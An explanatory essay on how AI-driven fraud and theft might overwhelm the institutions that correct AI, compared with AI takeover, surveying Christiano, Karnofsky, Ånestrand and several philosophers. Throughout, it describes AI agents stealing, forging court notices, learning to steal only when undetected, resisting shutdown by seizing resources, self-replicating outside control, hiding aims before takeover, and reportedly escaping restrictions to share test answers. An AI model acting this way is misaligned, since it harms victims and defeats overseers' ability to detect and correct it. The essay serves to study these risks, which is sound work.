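# Societal collapse from AI-driven fraud, theft and disorder, compared with AI takeover

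## What the scenario claims

The *collapse pathway* is a scenario in which artificial intelligence (AI) wrecks a society through crime and disorder, without any single AI system seizing power. AI systems, and people using them, commit fraud and theft faster than police, courts, banks, regulators and AI developers can respond. The damage eventually disables the institutions that would have found and fixed the faults in the AI, so the faults remain. Philosophers and computer scientists have published several related ideas since 2019. Most of these treat crime as one of several harms, along with disinformation, unemployment and concentrated power, whereas the collapse pathway treats it as the main one. The scenario is an alternative to the better-known worry that a capable AI system will behave well until it is strong enough to take over.

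In a hypothetical case, a seventy-year-old woman gets a call in her grandson's voice, which software has cloned from a clip he posted. The caller says he has had an accident and needs money before his parents find out. That same afternoon, several thousand other customers of her regional bank answer calls that display the bank's own number. By evening, the bank's nine-person fraud team has more alerts than it can read in a week. It delays wage and rent payments while some of the thefts go through. The police take reports and open a file on perhaps one in fifty. Customers who sent the money themselves now deny it, a few of them dishonestly, and recordings of the calls can't settle the disputes because anyone could have faked them.

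To keep up, the bank's managers hand disputes to an AI system. A fault in the system makes it restore account access to callers who sound distressed in a certain way, and thieves soon learn to sound that way. Staff suspect this, but the bank leaves the system on because the logs are full of invented customers, the vendor blames forged complaints, the regulator's examiners are two years behind, and switching it off would leave forty thousand calls unanswered.

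Criminals already do something close to what the opening of that story describes. The grandson's call comes from *AI is supercharging money scams* (Samoa News), in which a finance professor cites a study where listeners recognised AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. *Bank impersonation* (Rivner, 2026) reports that criminals target hundreds of American banks and credit unions every week through their customers, and pick small ones because their staff are easier to overwhelm. Rivner, a fraud specialist writing in the trade press, gives no data for the claim. The faulty system that nobody can switch off is conjecture.

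### The chain

As a claim about cause and effect, the pathway has five steps.

1. AI raises the volume of fraud, theft and disruption.
2. Enforcement saturates: offences outnumber what investigators can handle, so each offender's chance of punishment falls.
3. People and institutions lose reliable ways to tell true from false.
4. The bodies that would correct AI lose capacity, money or authority.
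5. AI failures go uncorrected and add to the fraud, theft and disruption of step 1.

The scenario claims that crime and faults in AI systems reinforce each other. Crime exhausts the people who would fix the faults, and the unfixed faults lead to more crime. Without this feedback loop, rising crime and overstretched police would amount to a crime wave, and societies have survived many of those.

Volume rises because AI frees fraudsters from having to choose between scale and quality. Rivner points out that they used to either send ten million crude emails or have one skilled caller spend hours on one victim. An AI caller can be persuasive and run in thousands of copies. The recorded totals are still modest. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) was the first edition to count AI-related complaints. According to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), it recorded 22,364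 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to cyber-enabled crime of all kinds. However, the count leaves out victims who never reported and cases where nobody could tell that AI had played a part.

Saturation follows when the response depends on people. Rivner compares the assault on a small bank to a denial-of-service attack, which knocks a website offline by flooding it with requests. At the bank, the staff's capacity to make decisions runs out. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) makes the point more broadly, using *polycrisis* to mean several crises that interact to do more harm than they would separately. Money and staff used on one AI harm are unavailable for the next, just as Covid at its peaks left British health services with little to spare. A long run of disasters can also tire a society out, so that it uses its remaining resources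 poorly.

It also becomes harder to tell true from false. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a world in 2040 where synthetic documents look just like genuine ones. Public ways of checking claims stop working, and people doubt a message from a friend as much as anything else. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that AI now produces competent-looking judgment, such as ranking and certifying, at almost no cost. Verified information, known origin and legitimacy become scarce instead, and courts, journals and licensing bodies exist to supply legitimate judgment. A court might receive ten times as many well-drafted filings but have no more judges to determine which are honest.

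Institutions can also lose the ability to correct problems in ways that don't show up in their budgets. Bales argues that because wealthy people can buy private medical care and live in gated communities, those with the most influence feel the harm least and have the least reason to act. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a different route, in which police forces use AI to reduce complaints and eventually do so by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Crime figures would then improve while the problem grew.

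Whether the chain starts depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak expects defenders to gain more in cybersecurity. When writing code costs almost nothing, companies can fix bugs as well as add features, and even a small charity can afford AI security staff around the clock. But much fraud works by deceiving people, as when a caller convinces a woman that he is her grandson, and patching software does not prevent it. According to the Samoa News article, the insurer Resilience traced more than 85% of the losses in its claims for the first half of 2026 to attacks on people rather than systems. Barak thinks that people and AI systems checking together could be harder to fool than either alone, which would help households that had an AI system checking calls with them.

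Bales grants optimists that AI might make governments more capable, and that a few dramatic accidents might lead to careful regulation. He sets these possibilities aside because he wants to examine how things could go badly wrong. His argument therefore supports the claim that the chain of events is possible, but doesn't establish how likely it is.

### Where the harm comes from

For now, people using AI are the obvious source of AI-driven fraud, theft and disorder. They increasingly work through an *AI agent*, an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages, running code or moving money. In autumn 2025 the AI company Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign. An agent carried out 80% to 90% of the intrusion, according to the Samoa News article. An agent of this kind does what its user asks, so the wrongdoer is a person, and police can arrest that person if they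 find them.

Agents can also break rules to finish an assigned task. Suppose a company tells an agent to collect overdue invoices, and the agent sends forged court notices, which nobody asked for, because debtors pay when they get one. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers and users did not intend. This agent is misaligned in its means, though its aim is the one it was given. (Some definitions are broader. Under the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, the relevant intentions can be those of society as a whole, so a thief's obedient agent could count as misaligned too.) Barak calls failures like the invoice agent's "bounded misalignment" and thinks the term describes current models. In his view, they may misread a task or cut corners on it, but they generally do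 not pretend to do it while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, a second AI system can watch the first with little danger that the two will collude, which leaves at least one easy way to correct AI systems.

A *rogue agent* is an AI agent that runs outside the control of any person or organisation answerable for it. It might be a copy that a company lost track of, or a thief's tool that kept running after its owner went to prison. It need not be especially clever, but it has to pay for computing power, and theft is one way to do that. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano imagines an automated corporation that one day runs off with the money.

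These cases can overlap in practice, since a criminal's agent may go well beyond its instructions, but the distinction still matters for enforcement. The threat of prison can deter a thief, and a lawsuit can persuade the invoice company to fix or drop its agent. There is no one to jail or sue for a rogue agent's actions, so investigators have to find the machines it runs on or cut off its money.

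### What correction involves

A *correction mechanism* is any institution or practice that detects a failure, stops it and prevents its return. Audits, courts, the press and the retraining of a model all qualify. Between detecting and stopping comes the work of attribution, which makes four functions, and the bank from the invented case can illustrate each:

- Detect: an outside auditor samples the accounts that the AI system restored and finds that too many went to strangers.
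- Attribute: investigators replay the calls and establish that the fault lies in the model, rather than in the bank's settings or a corrupt employee.
- Stop: the regulator orders the bank to switch the system off, and the bank complies.
- Prevent: the developer retrains the model, tests it against the trick that the thieves used, and gets the corrected version to every other bank that runs it.

If any one of these fails, the fault remains. Fraud probably damages attribution most, because forged complaints and invented customers contaminate the records that investigators need. Attribution is hard even without fraud. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that where many agents interact, it may be difficult to identify when and how a failure occurred. Prevention is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer that hosts its model can update it for everyone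 at once, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make users install a fix.

Agents built on the same underlying model may suffer *correlated failure*, failing together from a shared cause, and an AI auditor built on that model could miss the fault it is meant to find. Evidence of this in deployed systems was limited when the report came out in February 2026. Barak instead stresses that where many organisations rely on a common AI layer, one patch can protect them all.

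Correction is also different from coping. The same report describes a resilient society as one that can resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. A bank that refunds its robbed customers has absorbed a shock and perhaps recovered from it, but the phone-answering system that let the thieves in is still running. Only adaptation, which changes the bank so that the next attack does less damage, overlaps much with correction. A society could spend heavily on the other three for years without removing any faults.

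### How it could end

Bales follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining *existential catastrophe* as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the clearest case. Ord also counts a collapse of civilisation from which people never recover, and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A disaster that kills millions falls outside the definition if the survivors can rebuild. Only some of the collapse pathway's four possible endings meet the definition.

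- Disorder, then recovery. Banks rebuild their identity checks, courts adopt new rules of evidence, and developers repair their systems, perhaps after a *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable incident that prompts people to act. This is not an existential catastrophe, however many savings it destroys.
- Lasting institutional decay. Fraud becomes chronic, those who can afford private protection buy it, and public bodies keep their names and little of their power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) connects slow erosion of this general kind with an older category of existential risk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "whimper", which may take a long time to play out. Decay counts as existential only if it is permanent and deep enough to rule out a good future. An authoritarian government that came in to restore order, and never left, could bring about the same result.
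- Permanent collapse. This is an existential catastrophe by definition, and it asks a great deal of the word "permanent". Fraud alone seems unlikely to do it. On Kasirzadeh's account of *accumulative risk*, existential risk that builds up from many smaller AI harms, the harms weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse that it cannot reverse. She allows for local recoveries along the way, so a few better years would not prove that the danger had passed.
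- A later takeover by AI, made easier by the disorder. By then people may have handed AI systems much of the power already, Bales argues, and a society short of capacity will be slower to notice an attempt or agree on a response. A takeover that drove humanity extinct, or shut people out of control for good in a world they would not choose, would be an existential catastrophe.

Takeover does not require prior disorder. In its usual form, *competent takeover*, misaligned AI hides its aims, avoids small crimes that would expose it, and seizes control once it expects to succeed. *What failure looks like* argues that training selects systems that perform well, and that a system seeking influence for its own ends will also perform well, because it gains influence by looking useful and harmless. It makes money for its owners and gives sensible advice. Tests meant to screen it out may only favour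 better imitations of harmlessness. Once society depends too heavily on automation to recover from a correlated failure, the system no longer has the same incentive to cooperate, and it stops. As Bales notes, the traditional argument requires AI that is both extremely power-seeking and extremely capable, and sceptics doubt one or the other. The collapse pathway requires neither, but it makes the strong assumption that institutions repeatedly fail to correct much weaker systems.

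## Published scenarios of disorder

Four published stories try to show how institutions might keep failing to correct AI systems that cheat and steal. The stories differ on how capable the AI is, whether it has aims of its own, and whether people recover. Fraud or theft occurs in all four, but it does not cause the final damage in any of them.

### When profit rewards theft

Christiano's *What failure looks like* has two parts, and crime has a different cause in each. In the first, AI systems are very effective at raising whatever metric people give them, and they have no hidden aims. Christiano observes that trial and error works only for goals people can measure quickly. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it can't test in the same way whether voting for her would be wise.

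Profit is one of these easily measured goals. For a long time, a company's easiest way to raise profit may be to sell people things they are glad to have bought. Christiano expects that a powerful enough search will eventually find more profitable methods, and he lists manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Suppose a home insurer lets an AI system test ten thousand variations of its claims process to raise profit. One variation requires a receipt that most people threw away years ago. Claimants give up, profit rises, and the system keeps the requirement, although nobody at the company decided to cheat anyone.

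For a while people can correct this by spotting the abuse, choosing a better measure and banning particular tricks. As the economy grows more complicated, that work becomes too hard for them, and they hand it to AI systems that pursue some other easily measured number. One result is the police force that suppresses complaints. Another is a legislature whose laws appear to address problems but make them harder for voters to see. Detection fails first because the figures that would reveal a problem are the ones AI systems are working to improve.

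Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong. People really would be getting richer for a while, and well-informed observers could reasonably argue that AI systems were behaving no worse than corporate lobbyists. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

How far this goes probably depends on whether some measurements stay independent. A police force can discourage people from filing complaints, but it has little influence over a statistics office that asks a random sample of households whether they were robbed. The survey stays independent only as long as the office doesn't hand it to a system with similar incentives.

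### A cascade of automation failures

In the second part of Christiano's story, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. His examples include an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources when officials discover its bad behaviour and try to switch it off. Christiano acknowledges that there is no clean line between a system pursuing a measure that has broken down and a system that was never pursuing the measure. An investigator would find the same money missing in both cases, but a better measure would help only in the first.

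Safeguards against influence-seeking systems work only while the people or programs running the safeguards understand more than the systems do. Christiano also argues that if people fix every minor failure quickly, they may never suffer a medium-sized one that would prompt an expensive response.

The catastrophe would probably begin during a crisis such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock would push a few automated systems outside the conditions their developers trained them for, and they would malfunction. These malfunctions would worsen the crisis and push more systems outside their training. Frightened people would also start behaving in unusual ways.

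Suppose a cyberattack stops card payments in one country for four days. Automated lenders treat missed payments as defaults and freeze credit. Supermarkets' ordering systems have no data from a period without card sales, so they cancel deliveries. Fraud detectors flag almost every customer because everyone's spending is unusual, and thieves go undetected amid the false alarms.

Brittle automation alone could cause this kind of breakdown, without any AI system having aims of its own, and societies have recovered from bank panics and blackouts that spread in much the same way. Christiano thinks people could not recover from his version, because misaligned, influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards and be too sophisticated to remove. He also describes a bloodless variant, in which military leaders find that their automated forces ignore an order, and then that their means of responding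 have the same defect.

One commenter on Christiano's post complained that its wording leads people to imagine a future without robot armies, even though AI control of military power is part of the story. The commenter cited a Vox article that had summarised the first part of the post as human irrelevance. Christiano published a second story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, in 2021, and by late 2026 he was speaking about takeover directly. In the lecture series *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, though he says that no quantitative model supports any particular number.

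### When punishment teaches concealment

*How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a 2023 post on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes theft that begins earlier and for a more ordinary reason. Karnofsky assumes that AI able to transform the world arrives soon, that the world is otherwise much like today's, and that nobody prepares much. In his scenario, companies test their products and fix the faults they find, because few customers will pay for a chatbot that insults them.

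Early AI systems have small faults that retraining seems to fix. A company sets up situations in which its customer-service system might give false or offensive answers, then penalises those answers and rewards better ones, and the problems become much rarer. Later, companies give more capable systems open-ended instructions, such as finding a trading strategy that makes money. Some of these systems make money by stealing from other people's bank accounts. The companies respond by penalising the theft, as they did with the earlier faults.

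Karnofsky argues that a system could learn from this either not to steal or not to steal when people are likely to find out. Either lesson would have prevented every theft the company caught, so the company can't tell from those cases which one the system learned. Thefts that nobody notices still look like successful trading and earn rewards.

If a theft brings the system a reward of *g*, and the company has a chance *q* of detecting it and imposing a penalty of *L*, the theft changes the system's reward by *g* − *qL* on average. Training therefore discourages theft only where *q* is greater than *g*/*L*. If *g* is 1 and *L* is 20, training discourages thefts with more than a 5% chance of detection and encourages those with a lower chance.

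Suppose a trading system commits 100 clumsy thefts a month, of which the company detects half, and 100 subtle ones, of which it detects one. If retraining ends only the clumsy thefts, detected thefts fall by 98%, from 51 a month to 1, while actual thefts only halve. In Karnofsky's story, an enthusiast at an AI company points to a chart with much the same shape and predicts that a big enough model should essentially never have a concerning incident. A worried colleague replies that the systems may just be getting cleverer and more patient. The company can't settle the argument because it judges its retraining by the incidents it detects.

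Karnofsky sees some use in a system that behaves well whenever someone might catch it. If audits were common enough, it would have to behave well most of the time. The collapse pathway weakens that protection because overwhelmed investigators detect a smaller share of offences. A system that had learned to steal only when it was unlikely to be caught would then steal more, even if the system itself had not changed.

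Evidence for the argument is mixed. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* makes a similar prediction about reward hacking, in which an AI system games its score instead of doing the task properly. It predicts, without experimental evidence, that systems may come to understand which misbehaviour people can detect and regularly engage in the kind people can't. In his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn reports that training against scheming (covertly pursuing unintended aims) reduced it significantly but did not eliminate it. In his introduction to Christiano's lectures, Rob Wiblin summarises part of their evidence by saying that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. This is enough to make Karnofsky's mechanism credible, but his story needs it to happen with many systems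 at many companies, and to continue after people have heard of the problem.

Companies could also avoid some of this by limiting what each system can do. A system that only predicts share prices doesn't need to be able to break into banks, and a separate program could place the trades and record where the money came from. But building systems this way takes time and money, and general-purpose models come with many abilities that a given job doesn't require. As the models become more reliable, managers will be more tempted to give one a web browser and a goal and leave it unsupervised.

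Towards the end of the story, an AI system commits a theft larger than the earlier ones, taking a huge sum from a bank whose own AI systems have disabled its security. Investigators suspect that all of these systems planned to share the proceeds. Many people call for a halt to AI development, while others dismiss the incident as an anomaly. By the time investigators have diagnosed one system, developers have greatly improved on it. AI systems end up with essentially all the power, and people either die out or live under their control.

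Karnofsky's main story ends in takeover, with theft as a warning sign and a source of funds. A short list he adds afterwards is closer to the collapse pathway. In it, AI systems do what their users want, and companies sell them to anyone. Propaganda becomes so widespread that people can't tell true claims from false ones, and the least cautious users gain outsized influence. He gives this only a few lines and doesn't explain why institutions fail to respond.

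### A hundred thousand rogue agents

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) gives dates and numbers for the spread of rogue AI agents that copy themselves. Alvin Ånestrand, who blogs about AI forecasting, wrote it as an alternative to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a race to build superhuman AI.

In his story, the first wave begins in mid-2026, when someone releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. Some people deploy it carelessly. Others launch copies on purpose and give them money to start with. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running, with four kinds of goal:

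- 70% earn money, legally or illegally.
- 20% carry out cyberwarfare, using resources that states gave them.
- 7% have miscellaneous goals, such as helping as many people as possible or spreading a particular message.
- 3% have destructive goals.

Moneymakers dominate because many start with help from the people who launched them, and because they can spend their income on computing power to run more copies. If the wave began with a thousand copies in July, their number would have to double about every two and a half weeks to reach 100,000 in November. The population reaches about a million in early 2027 and 1.7 million by the middle of that year. In the comments on the post, Ånestrand says he expected larger effects at first but decided that the model behind most of these agents is too large for more than a few million copies to run.

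Most of the moneymakers pay into accounts owned by the people and companies that launched them. Nobody controls these agents any longer, but the threat of arrest might still deter the people who profit from them. That threat would have no effect on the rest, which earn money only to make more copies of themselves.

Governments in the story know about the agents but can't stop them. They assemble teams to track the agents down, but eliminating them all would mean shutting down most data centres, which would cost too much. Investigators concentrate on the destructive 3% and leave ordinary fraud for later. A cloud provider realises that a powerful model may be running on its machines, but has no incentive to report it because the authorities would probably confiscate the equipment without compensation. The provider, or one of its employees, sells copies of the model instead. One commenter proposed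 that OpenBrain could use its stronger model to examine the public one and, if it proved dangerous, lobby for laws against releasing such models.

By early 2027 in this scenario, scams, hacking and cyberwarfare have unsettled the economy, and some protests against AI draw more than 50,000 people. Even with a million rogue agents in the world, only 8% of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem, slightly more than the 5% in the original *AI 2027*.

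Later in the scenario, a terrorist group tries to develop a biological weapon, and an engineered pandemic breaks out in August 2027. Ånestrand leaves open whether the terrorists or careless researchers caused it. In October, a much more capable system, Agent-4, escapes from OpenBrain. The United States and China respond by jointly building an aligned superintelligence and introducing secure hardware that keeps rogue agents from getting computing power. Agent-4's successor negotiates a settlement and receives territory in space.

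Ånestrand thinks constant crises would sustain the political will to cooperate, so disorder in his story helps bring about repair. This usefully challenges the collapse pathway, which assumes that disorder weakens the people who would repair things. But his governments cooperate only after a pandemic and the escape of an AI system that might defeat them. The story gives little reason to expect the same response to fraud, which tends to cause millions of separate losses.

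### Ånestrand's forecasts and the record

Ånestrand's first date held up fairly well. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and soon got onto the internet. It dates the big waves of online activity to June and the first hacks of other companies to July. Ånestrand also foresaw online communities of agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, that used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test.

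The agents got loose from a company's own training and testing, whereas Ånestrand expected the public release of a model to start the wave. Ånestrand also counts only systems that have fully escaped, and these agents don't seem to have done so. Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that by October 2026 AI systems had broken into other people's computers and broken out of their own restrictions, but that full escape remained hypothetical.

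Judging by the public record, the figure of 100,000 was far too high. Joshua Achiam wrote in 2026 that the number of rogue AIs was unclear and that he "wouldn't be terribly surprised" if it was already above zero. Achiam was OpenAI's chief futurist until July, according to Forbes BiH's *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*, an article in Bosnian. In the passage that ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) quotes, he adds that any existing rogue AIs are probably not very good at what they do and would not last long without human help. He expects many within a few years. He thinks they would have to compete for resources with AI systems better aligned with people, and he does not expect the catastrophe that others predict.

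Undiscovered agents could raise the true figure, but probably not to anywhere near 100,000. In Ånestrand's story, a population of that size causes a public panic and makes governments rush to respond. In reality, volunteers made many of the discoveries. Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* describes how a group called Swarmchasers found a fleet of agents on a cloud platform run by the Chinese company Tencent and warned that there were probably more. Tencent confirmed that the agents came from evaluations of third-party models. Unlike Ånestrand's agents, they had an organisation that could answer for what they did.

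There is no sign yet that most loose agents are earning money. Those on the wiki were looking for test answers, and those on Tencent's platform were trying to find out which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. Business Standard's *Worries about AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenario* (2026) reports sceptics' view that "rogue" agents have been working towards goals that people set. One of these sceptics, Columbia University computing professor Vishal Misra, argues that the agents communicated because their training rewarded it, and blames extremely lax security.

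*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists unauthorised resource acquisition and deception among the behaviours in the summer's incidents. The institute rates them at level 2 on a loss-of-control scale from 0 to 4. An agent that takes computing power to finish its task could still do a lot of damage, but unlike Ånestrand's moneymakers, it doesn't have to cover its own costs.

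Hacking ability, by contrast, arrived earlier than he expected. In his scenario, rogue agents hack about as well as human professionals in November 2026, and a model matches the best professionals in February 2027. Yudkowsky and colleagues credit Anthropic's Mythos model with nation-state-level hacking ability by March 2026. If they are right, something other than a general lack of skill kept the population of rogue agents down. Developers may have kept their most capable models from spreading.

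Ånestrand dates the later events, including the cooperation between the United States and China, to 2027 and 2028, so nobody can check them yet.

### Mediocre AI and lost expertise

In a fourth story, from 2025, a fictional company called Vastum buys an architecture firm, lays off 99% of its architects and offers customers a chatbot that designs buildings. AI never becomes especially capable in this story, and no agent escapes. The writer, who dismisses most stories about AI doom, wanted to show how people could ruin a society by relying on AI that is worse than the experts it replaces.

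The fraud is in Vastum's sales pitch. Its chatbot only fills in a form. A conventional program then assembles the building design from a library of standard rooms, and low-paid workers secretly take over whenever a customer becomes frustrated. A property developer uses the service to design an apartment block, which turns out to have a basement in the wrong place, no boiler room and a permanent mould problem. The service is so cheap that he still makes a larger profit than he would have with real architects, while his tenants live with the defects. Humans carry out all of the deception. The writer based this part on real cases, including an "AI shopping app" that turned out to be a call centre in the Philippines.

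In this scenario, companies save money by removing the experts who would correct mistakes. An architect would have told the developer that some of his ideas were bad. The same thing happens in medicine, teaching and science. Academics and journalists object, but technology companies control most of the media and portray the critics as protecting their jobs. Politicians own shares in AI companies. Even the people who warn about dangerous AI believe the hype, and they blame every failure on an emerging superintelligence until the public stops listening to them.

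As in the collapse pathway, a feedback loop develops, but incompetence drives it instead of crime. The remaining experts spend their time repairing AI mistakes. Each year AI systems have fewer experts to learn from, so the systems get worse and make more mistakes. Planes crash, blackouts become frequent and shops run out of household goods. Eventually, officials connect an AI-built warning system to the nuclear arsenal. The system has passed more than a million hours of simulated tests, but it mistakes a cluster of balloons for missiles and starts a war that returns humanity to the Stone Age.

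The writer considers this very unlikely because it would require a public much more receptive to AI and an oligarchy strong enough to resist the backlash. But it would require much less of AI than a takeover would, and it could happen even if AI systems meant well.

The writer's expectation of little progress outside areas with plenty of data has held up poorly. By late 2026, Wiblin's introduction to Christiano's lectures treated the automation of mathematics as having already happened. Better AI reduces the number of jobs in which replacing an expert would be disastrous, although the danger lasts as long as people's trust in AI grows faster than its abilities. The nuclear war also depends heavily on a single reckless decision, and without that decision the story ends in a poorer and more dangerous society that could still rebuild.

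### What a scenario can show

| Story | Main assumption | How fraud or theft enters | What fails, and why | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What failure looks like* | AI pursues easily measured goals, and some systems seek influence | Profit rewards manipulation and theft; an automated company takes the money | Detection, because AI manipulates the measures | Gradual loss of control, or a cascade with no recovery |
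| Karnofsky | Powerful AI arrives soon and people prepare little | AI systems told to make money steal it | Retraining, because it penalises only detected theft | AI takeover |
| Ånestrand | Capable models spread and copy themselves | Most rogue agents earn money, many by crime | Shutdown, because there are too many agents | Pandemic, then cooperation and a settlement |
| The Vastum story | AI stays mediocre and people trust it anyway | A company passes off hidden human labour as AI | Expert criticism, because companies dismiss the experts | Nuclear war |

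The collapse pathway requires that fraud and theft could disable a society's institutions by themselves, which none of these scenarios show. In them, crime funds something, conceals something or serves as a warning, and a larger event then causes the worst damage. Anyone who believes in the collapse pathway will have to argue for it on other grounds.

The stories can show that a sequence of events is coherent, which is useful when someone claims it is impossible. Karnofsky, for instance, describes how a company could retrain an AI system that stole, see excellent results and still have a system that steals. His story answers the objection that any company would simply retrain such a system, but it does not establish how often retraining would fail in this way. Ånestrand acknowledges this limit in *what if agent 4 breaks out*, where he compares several scenarios about escaped AI and says he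 is not trying to judge which is most plausible.

Adding detail to a story can't make it more probable, and usually makes it less so. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Yet a detailed story often feels more likely than a vague one. Wei Dai, who writes about AI risk, raised the worry in the comments on *What failure looks like* that a vivid account of one danger can lead readers to think it is the main or only one.

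Christiano says that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be highly unlikely, but he is still worried because many different sequences could lead to a similar result. A hundred incompatible stories with a 0.1% chance each would add up to 10%. Ånestrand's figure for November 2026 proved wrong, which therefore counts against his timeline, and particularly against rapid self-funded replication, but has little bearing on whether retraining teaches concealment or on what happens to a society that dismisses its experts.

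## Philosophical arguments that small harms can add up to catastrophe

The philosophers Kasirzadeh and Bales have argued that AI harms a society could survive individually might together destroy it. Their arguments don't depend on any particular scenario. Kasirzadeh describes a general kind of process, and Bales splits the claim into parts that critics can challenge separately. Neither paper is mainly about crime, so their reasoning supports the collapse pathway only where it holds for crime.

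### Decisive and accumulative risk

Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls *decisive* risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent system that takes over the world's factories and power supplies to make more paperclips. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord says that by catastrophe he means a single decisive event "rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum".

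Her alternative is accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken a society before a trigger causes it to collapse. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

Suppose a society can recover from any shock smaller than some size *R*. A decisive catastrophe is a shock larger than any realistic *R*. In an accumulative catastrophe, the shock may be fairly ordinary, but *R* has been shrinking for years.

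In a good year, a city can cope with a two-day power cut. Hospitals switch to generators, shopkeepers let regular customers pay later, and people follow the instructions the council sends to their phones. If the same power cut came after a decade of AI-driven fraud, people could die. A hospital might have spent its generator money on a ransom, shopkeepers might have stopped giving credit, and people might ignore the council's message because the last forty like it were scams. An inquiry would still name the power cut, rather than the fraud, as the cause of the deaths.

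### What systems analysis adds

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to examine how AI harms interact. A list that describes how bad each harm is leaves out these interactions. The analysis traces a disturbance from its source, through the connections that spread it, to the point where its effects begin to grow. If they grow past a threshold, the whole system can shift abruptly into a different state, as a glass under rising pressure holds for a while and then shatters.

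She describes two ways that a disturbance can grow. One is an error cascade, in which AI systems build on each other's mistakes. A bank's system might wrongly mark a shopkeeper as a fraudster. A credit agency's system copies the mark, and a wholesaler's system stops her deliveries because of the credit report. The other is a feedback loop. Without stock, the shopkeeper misses her loan payments, and the bank's system counts the missed payments as confirmation that she is a fraudster.

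A superintelligent system with access to everything could spread disruption everywhere at once, and in the paperclip story nothing resists it. Accumulative risk starts with many ordinary AI systems, each of which affects only some parts of society. Their separate disruptions must combine and amplify one another before they threaten society as a whole. Kasirzadeh says that as this happens, society loses its ability to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make the existing ones worse. The collapse pathway relies heavily on this last claim, but she presents it as part of the hypothesis without deriving it, and she leaves the computer simulations that might support it to future work.

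Her paper illustrates the process with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the initials of its harms: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs by 2040. Criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal people's identities. For a long time, everyone assumes the break-ins are isolated incidents. Hijacked devices also form networks that flood power grids and communications with traffic.

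Then a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets, already unstable from AI manipulation, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too divided to restore order. Small faults in AI systems, harmless in normal times, now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

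Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a sufficiently fragile society, but the trigger in her story is a series of blackouts across three continents. Those would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so readers can't tell how much the earlier harms contributed. A story in which a weakened country collapsed after a two-day power cut would have illustrated her hypothesis better, though it would have been harder to believe.

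She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This is a good reason to expect shocks to spread further than they once did, but a weaker reason to expect the damage to last, because help can travel along the same connections. The historical record of recoveries is more direct evidence of whether damage lasts.

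### Damage that nobody notices

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, explains why people might fail to notice that their society is becoming fragile, or fail to act on it. Her model case is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so the shortages didn't cause the kind of failure that would have led to stricter rules. The banking system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point.

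Fraud fits this pattern only in part. Victims usually notice that their money has gone and complain, so a rise in fraud is much easier to see than a fall in bank reserves. A loss of spare capacity among investigators and courts is easier to overlook. A fraud unit that loses its two most experienced investigators may close as many cases as before for a year or so by taking the simple ones. A government could therefore track its fraud losses closely and still not know how near its courts and investigators were to being overwhelmed.

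Vredenburgh recommends testing for this kind of weakness in advance. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have widely used stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could meet its obligations after a sudden shock. A justice ministry could similarly estimate what would happen to its courts if fraud complaints rose tenfold for three months.

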